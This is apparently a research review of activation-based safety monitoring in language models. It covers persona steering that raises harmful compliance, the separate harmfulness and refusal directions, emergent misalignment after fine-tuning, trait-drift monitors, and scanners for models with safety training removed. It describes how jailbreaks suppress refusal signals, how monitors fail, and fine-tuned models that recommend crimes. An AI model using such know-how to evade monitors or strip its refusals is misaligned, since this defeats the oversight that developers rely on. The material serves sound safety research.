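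Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to 3.8% of the requests when prompted only with a description of the conscientious and agreeable persona, about the same as with the neutral persona. When the researchers steered the model toward the conscientious and agreeable persona, the rate was 81.8%, the highest of all 24 personas and above the 66.2% for a composite of narcissism, psychopathy and manipulation. The rate rose in all eight areas. For the persona with low conscientiousness, it fell from 41.4% with prompting to 29.5% with steering.

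The table gives harmful-compliance rates for the four models, with the prompted figures taken from the description alone.

| Model | Neutral persona, prompted | Other 24, prompted (average) | Other 24, steered (average) | Range when steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.3% | 17.3% | 61.8% | 8.7–81.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 10.7% | 31.6% | 10.8% | 9.5–11.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.8% | 25.2% | 9.4% | 1.3–44.5% |
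| Qwen3.5-27B | 4.3% | 28.9% | 3.5% | 1.5–5.2% |

The models largely agreed on which prompted personas were dangerous, with rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.96 between pairs of models. A developer who tested only prompts might therefore trust the ranking and miss Llama's behaviour under steering. The reversal is much clearer for the conscientious and agreeable persona than for all 24 personas together, where the rank correlation between prompted and steered harm on Llama was −0.37 and could fairly easily be due to chance (p = 0.074).

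Li and colleagues suggest that the narrow ranges for Gemma and the larger Qwen model reflect robust safety training, but the steering may instead have been too weak. Steered rates in these two models are almost the same as those of the prompted neutral persona, as one would expect if steering had no effect. The researchers used α = 1 on all four models but checked only on Llama that this produced about as much personality as a prompt did. A step of fixed length disturbs a model less when its activations are longer.

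The pattern recurred in a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. With the conscientious and agreeable persona, 6.3% of the model's replies were harmful under prompting and 51.2% under steering at α = 1. The steering figure covers only four of the eight areas. A second reasoning model, QwQ-32B, showed no clear sign of the pattern.

### Conscientiousness and the refusal direction

Li and colleagues explain the Llama result geometrically. The vector for conscientiousness points slightly away from the refusal direction, with a cosine similarity of −0.164 averaged over 17 layers. Agreeableness also points away (−0.105), and neuroticism is the only trait that points toward refusal (+0.079). Steering toward high conscientiousness therefore removes some refusal, and steering toward high neuroticism adds some. Consistent with this, high neuroticism gave the lowest steered rate, 8.7%.

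A two-dimensional example shows how a prompt and a steering vector could produce the same trait reading but opposite behaviour. Suppose the first coordinate is refusal, the trait direction is (−0.6, 0.8), and the model starts at (1, 0). Steering two units along the trait direction moves it to (−0.2, 1.6), so refusal falls from 1 to −0.2. A prompt might instead move it to (1, 2.5), leaving refusal unchanged. Both states have a projection of 1.4 onto the trait direction, so a monitor that measures only this projection gives the same reading for both.

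The detailed results support the geometric account only in part. For four of the five traits, steering toward the pole that points away from refusal caused more harm than steering toward the opposite pole. The exception was extraversion, whose cosine similarity is close to zero. But steering toward *low* conscientiousness raised Llama's harmful compliance from the neutral 3.3% to 29.5%, when the account implies it should have made the model safer because it pushes toward refusal. All ten single-trait personas were above the neutral rate when steered, whichever way they pointed. The angle to the refusal direction may therefore help explain why some steering directions are worse than others, but much of the harm seems to come from something they all share.

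The geometric explanation fits other models less well. In Qwen3.5-9B, all five trait directions point the same way relative to the refusal direction as they do in Llama, yet steering toward high conscientiousness alone produced only 3.5% harmful replies, compared with 2.8% for the neutral persona. High agreeableness alone produced 8.0%, but the two traits together produced 23.5%, more than their separate effects would suggest. Li and colleagues therefore present the geometry as an explanation for Llama and recommend measuring it separately in each model.

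### Steering strength and unnatural states

Li and colleagues tested whether steering looks more dangerous than prompting only because it imposes the persona more forcefully. They varied the steering strength α from 0.25 to 2 for five personas on Llama. At 0.25, steering produced less harm on average than prompting, yet the reversal in persona ranking between the two methods was strongest, with a rank correlation of −0.90. The conscientious and agreeable persona was not safer than the careless one at any strength tested. Five personas are very few for a rank correlation, but the result is evidence against the idea that the reversal requires strong steering.

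The researchers also looked for the α at which steered replies expressed the personas about as strongly as prompted ones. A judge model rated replies to 50 everyday prompts on each trait, from −2 to 2. The best overall match was α = 1, the value they had already used. For the conscientious and agreeable persona, 0.75 matched slightly better, with a gap of 0.33 points instead of 0.41. A mismatch that small seems unlikely to explain a rise from 3.8% to 81.8%.

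A deeper objection is that steering may put a model in states it never reaches by itself, in which case its behaviour there is weak evidence of its behaviour in use. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove a strong version of the premise. The number of prompts up to a given length is finite, so they produce a finite set of points in a continuous space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Under fairly general assumptions about the network, the probability that a steered activation lands exactly on one of these points is zero. Even if a vector were chosen to force a match at one token, the two sequences of activations would almost surely differ at the next.

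They also tested three small models by steering their activations along a refusal direction or an "evil" persona vector. An algorithm that reconstructs prompts from activations succeeded on ordinary activations but failed at the first token on every steered one.

The theorem is less damaging than it sounds because it concerns only exact matches between steered and natural states. It would apply equally to a push a billion times smaller, which would presumably leave behaviour unchanged. The more important question is whether steered states are close enough to natural ones for later layers to process them normally, which Mishra and colleagues leave open. One hypothesis in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) is that steering fails because a large push may give later layers inputs unlike any in training.

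In *Persona Non Grata*, steering moved Llama's activations three to five times as far from their starting point as prompting did, which gives some reason for concern. In some later layers, the cosine similarity between steered and prompted activations for the same persona fell below 0.2, while the similarity between the two kinds of prompt averaged 0.83 or more. This comparison appears to use α = 4, however, so the activations behind the 81.8% figure may be less extreme. The steered replies for that persona were also coherent and on topic, so a general breakdown of the model is unlikely.

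The study did not compare its results with steering along random directions of the same length. *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* (2026) included this comparison in an experiment on Gemma and found that steering along a harmful direction raised compliance, while random directions left it at zero. Without the same control on Llama, where steering along any single trait raised harm, it is unclear how much of the effect is related to personality.

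The controls make it unlikely that steering strength alone explains the reversal, but they don't show that an ordinary conversation could put Llama in the same state. The steered result describes a real risk when someone can edit the activations, as anyone running an open model can. The prompted result is more relevant to a monitor that reads activations during normal use, and under prompting the conscientious persona was among the safest. An alarm set to trigger on high conscientiousness because of the steering experiment would probably flag the wrong conversations.

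### Registering harm without refusing

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless requests that it refused. They chose these exceptions to separate harm from refusal, which usually occur together. They recorded activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting that closes the user's turn. Activations for accepted harmful requests were close to those for other harmful requests at the first position, but close to those for other accepted requests at the second.

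Zhao and colleagues extracted two directions, one for harmfulness and one for refusal, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2. Adding either one made models refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates alone couldn't show that the directions do different things. They therefore asked the model whether a request could cause harm and had it answer "Certainly" or "No". For a request about baking a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

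The cake example is ambiguous because "No" is both the correct answer and a word typical of refusals. Commenting on Zhao and colleagues' online summary, a reader objected that answering "No" is not the same as refusing to answer. The researchers agreed that the direction may work in a shallow way, by triggering words associated with refusal. The request about making a bomb is more informative, because adding the refusal direction changed the correct "Certainly" to "No", while a direction that encoded harm should have reinforced "Certainly".

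Later work supports the separation but suggests that what refusal depends on may differ between models. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, erased the refusal direction in OLMo-3-7B. Refusals fell from 25% to zero, while the model's score on moral judgments fell only from 0.75 to 0.73. Swapping parts of the activations between matched requests indicated that refusal in this model depends on a narrow signal of harm and hardly at all on broader moral content. Refusal in Llama appeared to depend on the broader content too, and the result for Qwen was inconclusive.

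The harmfulness reading also has a practical weakness in that a raw score could change a good deal just because a request ends with a different word. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) measured a harm direction at the last token of the instruction, the position that Zhao and colleagues recommend. In 71 of 75 training runs, the identity of that token explained the differences in projection between prompts. After the researchers corrected for the token, models trained in the same way still agreed fairly well on which prompts scored high (a correlation of 0.74), so the reading reflects more than the last token.

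If the harmfulness and refusal signals are separate, a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal high. *HARC* (2026) reports attacks that suppress one or both signals while the model processes the prompt. The signals return during the reply, too late to stop it, so a monitor that reads only the prompt would miss some of these attacks. *SEAM* (2026) found a similar gap in the behaviour of computer-using agents, which often identified a harm when asked about it but still confirmed the harmful action.

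Ghandeharioun and colleagues had looked for the opposite divergence, in which a safe reply hides harmful content. They skipped the later layers of Llama 2 13B when it generated the first word of its reply, then let it continue from there. The model answered 56% of the harmful requests when skipping from at least one of the layers they tried, compared with 39% normally. They conclude that harmful content persists in earlier layers and that safeguards act later. However, the best single layer reached only about 40%, so much of the increase came from trying many layers. The result is better evidence that different layers block different requests than that any one layer reveals the content hidden by a refusal.

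As a safety indicator, a high harmfulness reading is mainly evidence about the request, while a refusal reading is closer to a prediction of the reply. Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness reading to build a request monitor, Latent Guard. The most worrying combination for an operator is high harmfulness with low refusal, which a single direction that mixes the two would hide.

### Directions that depend on the mode of use

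A direction can also lose much of its effect when the same model works in a different mode. In *When Think-with-Image Meets Safety*, Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes both images and text. They gave it harmful questions with images, either directly or after a harmless task in which it had used an image-processing tool. The earlier tool use reduced harmful replies from 34.2% to 22.3%. The researchers then built a "safety direction" in each mode and added or subtracted each one in both modes.

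Adding the direction from direct use reduced harmful replies in direct use from 36.6% to 23.8%, while adding the direction from tool use reduced them only to 34.5%. The direction from direct use also worked after tool use, where it reduced harmful replies from 19.8% to 11.9%. These figures come from 202 questions and a single judge model. The unsteered rate after tool use varied between 19.8% and 24.8% across batches, so the smaller differences deserve little weight. The difference between the two directions in direct use is more than twice that variation.

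Transfer is also limited between stages of training. In *harmfulness directions in olmo*, an exploratory report on the Olmo models, directions from any stage of post-training steered the finished chat model much more effectively than directions from late pre-training, which had modest effects.

Tian and colleagues' results also include an unusually direct example of a direction that separates safe from unsafe replies well but can fail to steer the model. At its best layer, the direction from tool use separated safe from unsafe replies in its own mode with an AUROC of 0.942, compared with 0.850 for the direction from direct use in its mode. Yet the tool-use direction had almost no effect when the researchers added it in direct use. A developer who chose it for its AUROC after tool use would therefore have picked the less effective one for making direct replies safer.

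## Internal drift during fine-tuning

Steering changes a model's activations but not its weights. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset, which changes the weights, so the same prompt produces different activations afterwards. This *drift* lasts longer than drift within a conversation. Developers save many checkpoints during fine-tuning, and testing the behaviour of each one is slow and costly. An internal measure that identified the bad checkpoints would save much of that work, but harmless training also changes activations.

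### Emergent misalignment and the toxic persona

The usual test case is emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025 when they fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts that the models began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues found a rate of 20% on eight questions they had selected, but only 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

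In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) produced the same effect with more ordinary training data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, personal finance and car maintenance, and every dataset made the model broadly misaligned. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives the example of a model trained on bad car advice that suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly.

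To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million learned features. They ran 44 test prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning and ranked the features by how much their average activity rose. They then steered the model with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. The most effective was one they named "toxic persona", which activates on quotations from morally dubious characters such as war criminals and fictional villains. Adding this feature to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned replies. When they subtracted it from the fine-tuned models, misalignment fell almost completely in those trained on insecure code but less in those trained on bad legal advice.

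The feature's rise also separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones, sometimes before tests of the models' replies had revealed any misalignment. OpenAI proposed building an early-warning system based on this. But the separation was a fairly easy test, because Wang and colleagues had ranked the features by their rise in nine misaligned models that were also among those used to test the feature. They report that any one misaligned model would have been enough to find the most relevant features, which makes the overlap less worrying.

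*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) repeated the analysis on four open models. As a control, it compared each misaligned model with one fine-tuned on good advice in the same field, so that changes due to the subject matter would cancel out. Activation rose for features linked to jailbreak personas, sarcasm and manipulation, and fell for those linked to refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity. But most of the 200 features with the largest changes had no evident connection with alignment. The researchers read descriptions of the features to choose about 30 promising ones per model, and a fifth of these caused misalignment when steered. Steering one feature in Gemma 3 27B raised the misalignment rate to 62%, compared with 35% in the worst fine-tuning run.

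How far a feature had moved during fine-tuning did not predict how strongly it could steer the model. A developer who monitors the features that move most could therefore be tracking by-products of training that have little effect on the model's behavior. Such a feature can still be a good warning sign if it reliably accompanies misalignment, but showing this requires testing it on training runs that were not used to select it.

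Nadaf gives stronger evidence that persona directions help cause the problem, though only for one model, Qwen2.5-14B. Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf had the model read identical replies after system prompts describing either a reckless or a cautious speaker, and used the differences to find a small set of directions. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. However, removing the persona directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour. The relevant directions already existed in the original model, so a developer could define them for monitoring before training starts.

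### Trait-space monitoring

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) built a monitor on that principle in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* and measured its error rates on new datasets. They first extracted seven directions from the original model, for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they wrote five system prompts that encourage it and five that discourage it, and paired each prompt with 30 varied questions. This gave 150 activations on each side, read at the last token before the reply. They applied the usual subtraction and scaled the result to length one to get the trait's direction. They then kept all seven directions fixed.

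During fine-tuning, they save a checkpoint every ten steps and run 115 neutral prompts through it, such as a request to explain how neural networks learn or a message from a lonely user. The model doesn't need to write any replies. They average the last-token activations over the prompts and compute the drift along each trait *t* as

Δₜ = (h̄ₖ − h̄₀) · dₜ / |h̄₀|

where h̄ₖ is the average activation at checkpoint *k*, h̄₀ is the average before training, and dₜ is the trait's direction. Dividing by the length of h̄₀ puts different models on a comparable scale, which matters because the lengths differed by a factor of about 80. The seven results form the checkpoint's *drift vector*.

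A regressor, a model that predicts a number, then converts the drift vector into an expected misalignment rate. The main version is a random forest, which averages many decision trees and can capture thresholds and combined effects that a linear model would miss. Nghiem and colleagues trained one forest for each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their calibration data came from 48 fine-tuning runs on four datasets, with 13 checkpoints per run. They measured each checkpoint's actual misalignment rate by having it answer 72 open-ended questions and having GPT-4o grade the answers. They call a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of its usable answers are misaligned, and the monitor raises an alarm when the predicted rate exceeds 6%.

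These labels are imprecise near the boundary. If all 72 answers are usable, four misaligned answers give a rate of 5.6% and five give 6.9%, so one answer can change whether a checkpoint is labeled dangerous.

The main test used 468 checkpoints from three other datasets: risky financial advice, subtly wrong professional advice, and number sequences with sinister associations. Of these, 217 were dangerous. The monitor missed four of them (1.8%) and raised five false alarms among the 251 safe ones (2.0%). Its AUROC was 0.989. The table compares the monitor with simpler ones on the same checkpoints.

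| Input | Regressor | Missed | False alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | Random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Seven traits | Linear | 16.6% | 21.1% | 0.936 |
| "Evil" persona vector | Linear | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| "Evil" persona vector | Random forest | 14.7% | 8.4% | 0.932 |
| Drift along the main axis | Random forest | 18.9% | 4.8% | 0.939 |
| Total distance moved | Random forest | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
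| Training loss | Random forest | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

The usual comparison is between the first and third rows. A single "evil" vector, which Nghiem and colleagues built with the published persona-vector method, flagged nearly all the dangerous checkpoints but also a quarter of the safe ones. However, part of the difference comes from the regressor. The seven traits did no better than the "evil" vector with a linear regressor, and did better only with a method that can use the traits in combination.

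The choice of traits matters. With seven directions unrelated to alignment, such as humour and formality, the random forest missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, and with seven random directions it missed 43.9%. But seven traits may be more than necessary. Nghiem and colleagues removed traits one at a time, using only the calibration data to decide which to drop, and a monitor using only the last remaining trait, honesty, missed just 2.8%. The most useful traits differed between models, so this is weak evidence that honesty alone would be enough for other models.

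### Distance and direction of drift

The main axis of the drift vectors in trait space accounts for 78.6% of their variation, and training usually moves models along it toward less harmlessness, less helpfulness and more power-seeking. Distance along this axis is not a reliable measure of danger. Two Llama runs had each moved about 0.49 along it, but 4.0% of answers were misaligned in the run trained on insecure code, compared with 29.2% in the run trained on subtly wrong advice. The runs had different profiles across the seven traits, which the distance along a single axis does not show.

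Harmless training can also cause drift. Nghiem and colleagues took a dataset of replies that endorse reckless behaviour in extreme sports and had GPT-4o write a safety-conscious reply to each of the same prompts. They then fine-tuned the four models separately on each version. The reckless replies led to average misalignment rates of 7.4% to 26.4%, depending on the model, and the careful ones to rates below 0.5%. Yet the careful replies produced 72% as much drift as the reckless ones in Llama and 65% as much in Qwen. Despite this drift, the monitor missed only 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and falsely flagged only 0.9% of safe ones. Four of its six misses were among Qwen's eight dangerous checkpoints, and all six had misalignment rates just above the threshold.

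Long training runs were harder to monitor. The researchers trained the models for 626 steps on Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions, and misalignment stayed below 6% throughout. An alarm based only on distance along the main axis flagged about 69% of these harmless checkpoints. Accounting for the number of training steps and adding a long benign run to the calibration data removed all the false alarms in three models and left 2.8% in Gemma. This version also caught every dangerous checkpoint in long runs on risky financial advice. Replacing the main axis with all seven traits made the long-run alarm less reliable, and one such version falsely flagged 95% of Llama's Alpaca checkpoints. Presumably, the traits that worked well in short runs led the classifier to learn details that didn't hold in longer ones.

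### False alarms when danger is rare

In the main test, 213 of the monitor's 218 alarms were correct. This proportion is so high partly because nearly half of the checkpoints were dangerous, which few developers would expect of their own training runs. Suppose instead that 1% of 10,000 checkpoints are dangerous. At the reported error rates, the monitor would catch about 98 of the 100 dangerous ones and falsely flag 2% of the 9,900 safe ones, or 198. The share of alarms that are correct would be

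98 / (98 + 198) ≈ 0.33

or about one in three. For the "evil" vector with its linear regressor, the same calculation gives about one in 27.

Alarms that are correct one time in three may still be useful if they only trigger a behavioural test. The developer would test about 300 checkpoints instead of 10,000 and find nearly all the dangerous ones. But if every alarm automatically stopped training, two in three stops would be mistaken.

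The 2.0% figure is also quite uncertain. The 468 checkpoints come from only 36 runs, and the 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate extends from 0.4% to 4.4%. If 1% of checkpoints are dangerous, about 71% of alarms would be correct at the low end of this interval and about 18% at the high end. The choice of regressor matters even more. Gradient boosting, another nonlinear method, missed only 2.3% of dangerous checkpoints using the same seven traits but falsely flagged 11.6% of safe ones. With 1% of checkpoints dangerous, about one in 13 of its alarms would be correct. The two methods had performed similarly on the calibration data, so a developer choosing in advance would have had little reason to prefer the random forest.

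All five false alarms occurred in runs that later became dangerous, so they were more like early alarms than mistakes. None occurred in the 12 runs that stayed safe, but all 12 used the number-sequence dataset, so the main test includes little variety in harmless training.

### Early warning

Of the 24 runs that became dangerous, the monitor's first alarm came before the misalignment rate crossed 6% in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. The average lead was 0.4 training steps. The monitor can therefore screen for existing misalignment with little compute, but these results give little support to the hope that internal measures would reveal misalignment in advance.

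Nadaf looked for an even earlier signal by measuring how much the first weight update in fine-tuning would raise the probability of misaligned answers relative to aligned ones. An update from insecure code raised this relative probability slightly more than one from the same code presented as teaching material. The measure also predicted which test prompts would later shift most, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80 between the predicted and actual changes.

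However, the reading would have been misleading as a warning about a dataset. The first update from ordinary, harmless chat data scored higher than the one from insecure code. After 375 steps of training, the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on the teaching version, the reverse of the order in the internal comparison. Nadaf's judge model was too coarse to measure such low rates precisely, so the reversal may be noise, but the expected difference in behaviour did not appear.

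### Limits of a calibrated monitor

The main results for trait-space monitoring come from *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Nghiem and colleagues applied the same monitors, with the same threshold, to full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. AUROC stayed at 0.92 to 0.93 for the seven-trait monitors, but the two nonlinear versions missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints. Drift built up over roughly 60 steps with LoRA but levelled off within ten steps under full fine-tuning, so the monitor's predicted rates were too low. Lowering the alarm threshold would have cut the random forest's misses to 8.9%, but choosing that threshold required labels from the full fine-tuning runs, which a developer relying on the monitor wouldn't have.

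Changing the model had less predictable effects. A random forest calibrated on the four original models detected every dangerous checkpoint in Phi-4 but none in Qwen 2.5, both with 14 billion parameters. Recalibrating on Qwen's own data reduced the miss rate from 100% to 16.4%. Even rewording the system prompts used to build the trait directions raised the miss rate from 1.8% to 8.8%, although AUROC hardly changed (0.984). As with the probes that Shire and Kim tested, the ranking of cases held up better than the threshold.

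The calibration data also needs enough examples of misalignment. In a separate test, Nghiem and colleagues withheld all three harmful-advice datasets from calibration and measured how well the monitor detected misalignment caused by them. It missed only 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints, which is good evidence that it can generalise to new subjects. When they also withheld the extreme-sports data, it missed 68.0%. Without that dataset, the calibration data contained no dangerous checkpoints for two of the four models and only three for another.

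The most serious failure occurred when fine-tuning started from a model that was already misaligned. The monitor raised an alarm in none of the nine test runs, because it measures movement away from the starting point and treats that point as safe. After recalibration, it flagged every checkpoint at the usual threshold, which is no more useful. A developer who fine-tunes someone else's model therefore needs another way to establish that it was safe to begin with. Nghiem and colleagues did not test deliberately hidden backdoors or training by reinforcement learning.

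### Personas before and after fine-tuning

Trait-space monitoring reduces each checkpoint to one average activation. A small exploratory study from 2026 instead measured how fine-tuning moves a whole set of personas. The researchers computed vectors for 48 to 200 roles per model family, along with the Assistant Axis, before and after training that caused emergent misalignment. Nearly all the roles moved in roughly the same direction. But the roles also shifted in a control model that stayed aligned after narrow fine-tuning, so the shift alone does not indicate misalignment.

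The rotation of the Assistant Axis was no more specific. The axis turned least in the aligned control, but in another control it turned as much as in the misaligned models. A mismatch in prompt format had made that control incoherent but not misaligned. A large rotation might therefore be a useful general sign that something has gone wrong, but it can't distinguish a misaligned model from an incoherent one. A more promising measure was how much further the Assistant had moved than the other roles. Within each model family, misalignment was higher where this difference was larger. With only three to five fine-tuned models per family, the measure needs testing on more models before it can serve as an indicator.

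*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) proposes that fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep personas apart. Models answered a questionnaire about moral values while playing 100 different characters. The share of GPT-4o's answers at either end of the rating scale rose from 19% to 73% after training on insecure code, and to 48% after training on secure code. Models also became less consistent when the same character answered the same question again. On the paper's measure, this consistency fell by 75% on average after insecure code and by 60% after secure code. Much of the damage therefore comes from fine-tuning itself, and a monitor without the secure-code comparison would have counted all of it as misalignment.

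Costa and Vicente found that the activations for different personas in Qwen3-235B varied along fewer directions after training on insecure code. In the final layer, their measure of this spread was 10.5% below the original, about 7 percentage points more than the change after training on secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, the difference between the two kinds of training was only about half a percentage point. The exploratory study had instead found that persona vectors spread over more directions in every fine-tuned model, including the controls. The studies used different models, layers and ways of building the vectors, and Costa and Vicente had only one training run per condition. Until someone explains the disagreement, neither a decrease nor an increase in spread is a reliable warning sign.

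### Several misaligned personas

The idea of a toxic persona suggests that a misaligned model should behave like one consistent bad character. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko tested this in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) by fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 32B on six harmful datasets. They gave each model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled more.

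The models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports chose the misaligned description in at least 96% of trials. Those trained on insecure code, bad security advice and bad legal advice chose the aligned description every time, but they were hardly safer. When Weckauff and colleagues took the worst of ten replies to each question, 97% of the security-advice model's were harmful, as were 92% of the legal-advice model's and 65% of the insecure-code model's. When shown one of their own harmful replies beside an alternative and asked which they would be more likely to write, the models in this second group tended to choose the alternative. The insecure-code model chose its own reply only 14% of the time.

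An early analysis of the activations was consistent with this. In every model, the direction that predicted harmful behaviour was nearly orthogonal to the direction that predicted the model's self-assessment. An internal measure built from statements such as "I am a safe assistant" could therefore look normal in a model that gives harmful advice. This fits the finding that the toxic persona feature rises across misaligned models, because the models may share a tendency to do harm but describe themselves differently. Developers should therefore build persona measures from harmful and harmless behaviour, and check them on models of both types.

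### Monitors after a model update

Fine-tuning also affects monitors that were not designed to track it. An operator may train a probe to flag harmful requests, then update the model without updating the probe. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested this with probes for four properties of a prompt: harmfulness, high stakes, private information, and whether the prompt was unsafe or only looked unsafe. Duan trained the probes on two models, applied up to 12 kinds of update, and repeated the comparison at six layers with five versions of each probe, for a total of 2,520 combinations.

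Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, did little harm to the probes. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in about 2% of cases and never fell below 0.70, Duan's limit for a usable probe. After LoRA fine-tuning, it fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases, and nearly 14% of the probes became unusable. Fine-tuning an already quantized model did the most harm, with drops of this size in 54% of cases. These failures are more serious than the threshold errors that Shire and Kim reported, because the probes ranked examples less accurately.

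Some types of probe degraded far more often than others. Across all the updates, performance fell by at least 0.05 in 57.1% of cases for private information, 35.9% for harmfulness and 7.9% for telling unsafe prompts from lookalikes. The last type rarely degraded even though some of the updates had retrained how the models refuse. A developer therefore can't judge whether a probe still works just from whether training targeted the related behaviour.

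In most cases the updated models still encoded the information, but differently. Probes that Duan retrained on these models typically recovered about 98% of the lost performance. Another repair needed no labelled examples. Duan ran the same prompts through the old and new models, fitted a map from the new activations to the old ones, and gave the mapped activations to the original probe. Of the 216 cases tested, 111 needed repair, and this method repaired all of them. Duan counted a probe as repaired if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or if its AUROC rose back above 0.70. The experiments used two fairly small models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters.

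This repair suits probes that classify prompts, because whether a prompt contains private information doesn't depend on which model processes it. In trait-space monitoring, however, mapping the new activations back to where the old ones lay would remove the drift that the monitor is supposed to measure, so a misaligned checkpoint would look like the original model.

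## Comparisons between whole models

Anyone can download an open model, train away its refusals and publish the result. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) cites a count of 8,608 public repositories of models altered to weaken their safety. A company that installs a downloaded model can't track its drift during fine-tuning, because the training happened elsewhere. The company needs to measure the finished model and compare the result with measurements of other models. This is harder than comparing checkpoints of one model, because unrelated models may differ in size, formatting and activation space as well as in safety.

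### The AMS scanner

Messenger's tool, the Activation-based Model Scanner (AMS), measures how far apart a model's activations are for harmful and harmless prompts. It uses 16 pairs of prompts that are similar in wording but not in danger. In one pair, the user asks how to build either an explosive device or a birdhouse at home. AMS records the activation at the last token of each prompt, finds a direction by the usual subtraction, and computes

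separation = (m₁ − m₀) / s

where m₁ and m₀ are the average projections of the harmful and harmless prompts onto the direction, and s is the typical spread within each group (the pooled standard deviation). If the averages are 9 and 1 and the spread is 2, the separation is 4. AMS tries the layers between 40% and 80% of the way through the model and keeps the largest value. A model passes if its separation is above 3.5, gets a warning between 2 and 3.5, and counts as critical below 2. The scan takes 10 to 40 seconds.

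Messenger scanned 14 models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and gave each 20 harmful requests. In the table, a base model is one with no chat training.

| Models | Number | Separation | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat models (Llama, Gemma, Qwen) | 6 | 4.55–8.37 | 5–57% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 1 | 1.39 | 95% |
| Llama base models | 2 | 0.48–0.69 | 75–88% |
| Dolphin, trained without refusals | 2 | 1.32–1.38 | 82–95% |
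| Llama with refusal direction removed | 1 | 3.33 | 93% |
| Gemma with refusal direction removed | 1 | 4.54 | 100% |
| DarkIdol, an uncensored Llama | 1 | 5.45 | 97% |

Separation and compliance had a correlation of −0.546 (p = 0.043), so separation accounts for about 30% of the variation in compliance between models. The rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models, was −0.423 and could be due to chance (p = 0.13).

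A low separation was a good reason to distrust a model, but a high one gave almost no information about how the model would behave. All six models with separations below 3.5 complied with at least 75% of the harmful requests. The eight models above 3.5 complied with between 5% and 100%, and the correlation among those eight is only about −0.14. Llama-3.2-3B had by far the largest separation and still complied six times as often as Gemma-2-9B.

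The sample has only 14 models, and nine of them are versions of Llama, so it provides less evidence than 14 unrelated models would. Each separation is also imprecise because it rests on only 16 pairs. When Messenger resampled the pairs, the 95% intervals had a median width of 3.36, almost as large as the passing score. AMS also uses the same pairs to choose the direction and to measure the separation, which tends to inflate the result. The separation of 8.37 for Llama-3.2-3B lies above its interval of 3.64 to 7.95. Messenger recommends reporting the lower end of the interval instead, but four of the six ordinary chat models would then fall below 3.5. The values for the two base models lie below their intervals, so inflation can't be the only problem.

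*Skin-Deep* (2026) reports separations for another 14 models on prompts that were not used to find the direction. The separations shrank by an average of only 0.07 on these new prompts, which is good evidence that they are real. They were substantial when the researchers used activations from the last token or averaged over all tokens, but weak when they used the first token.

Messenger scored replies crudely, by searching the first 250 characters of each for stock refusal phrases, so an unusually worded refusal or incoherent text from a base model could count as compliance. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (2026) confirms that this kind of string matching misses some refusals. The correlation stays at about −0.54 without the base models, but with only the remaining 12 models it is no longer significant at the 5% level.

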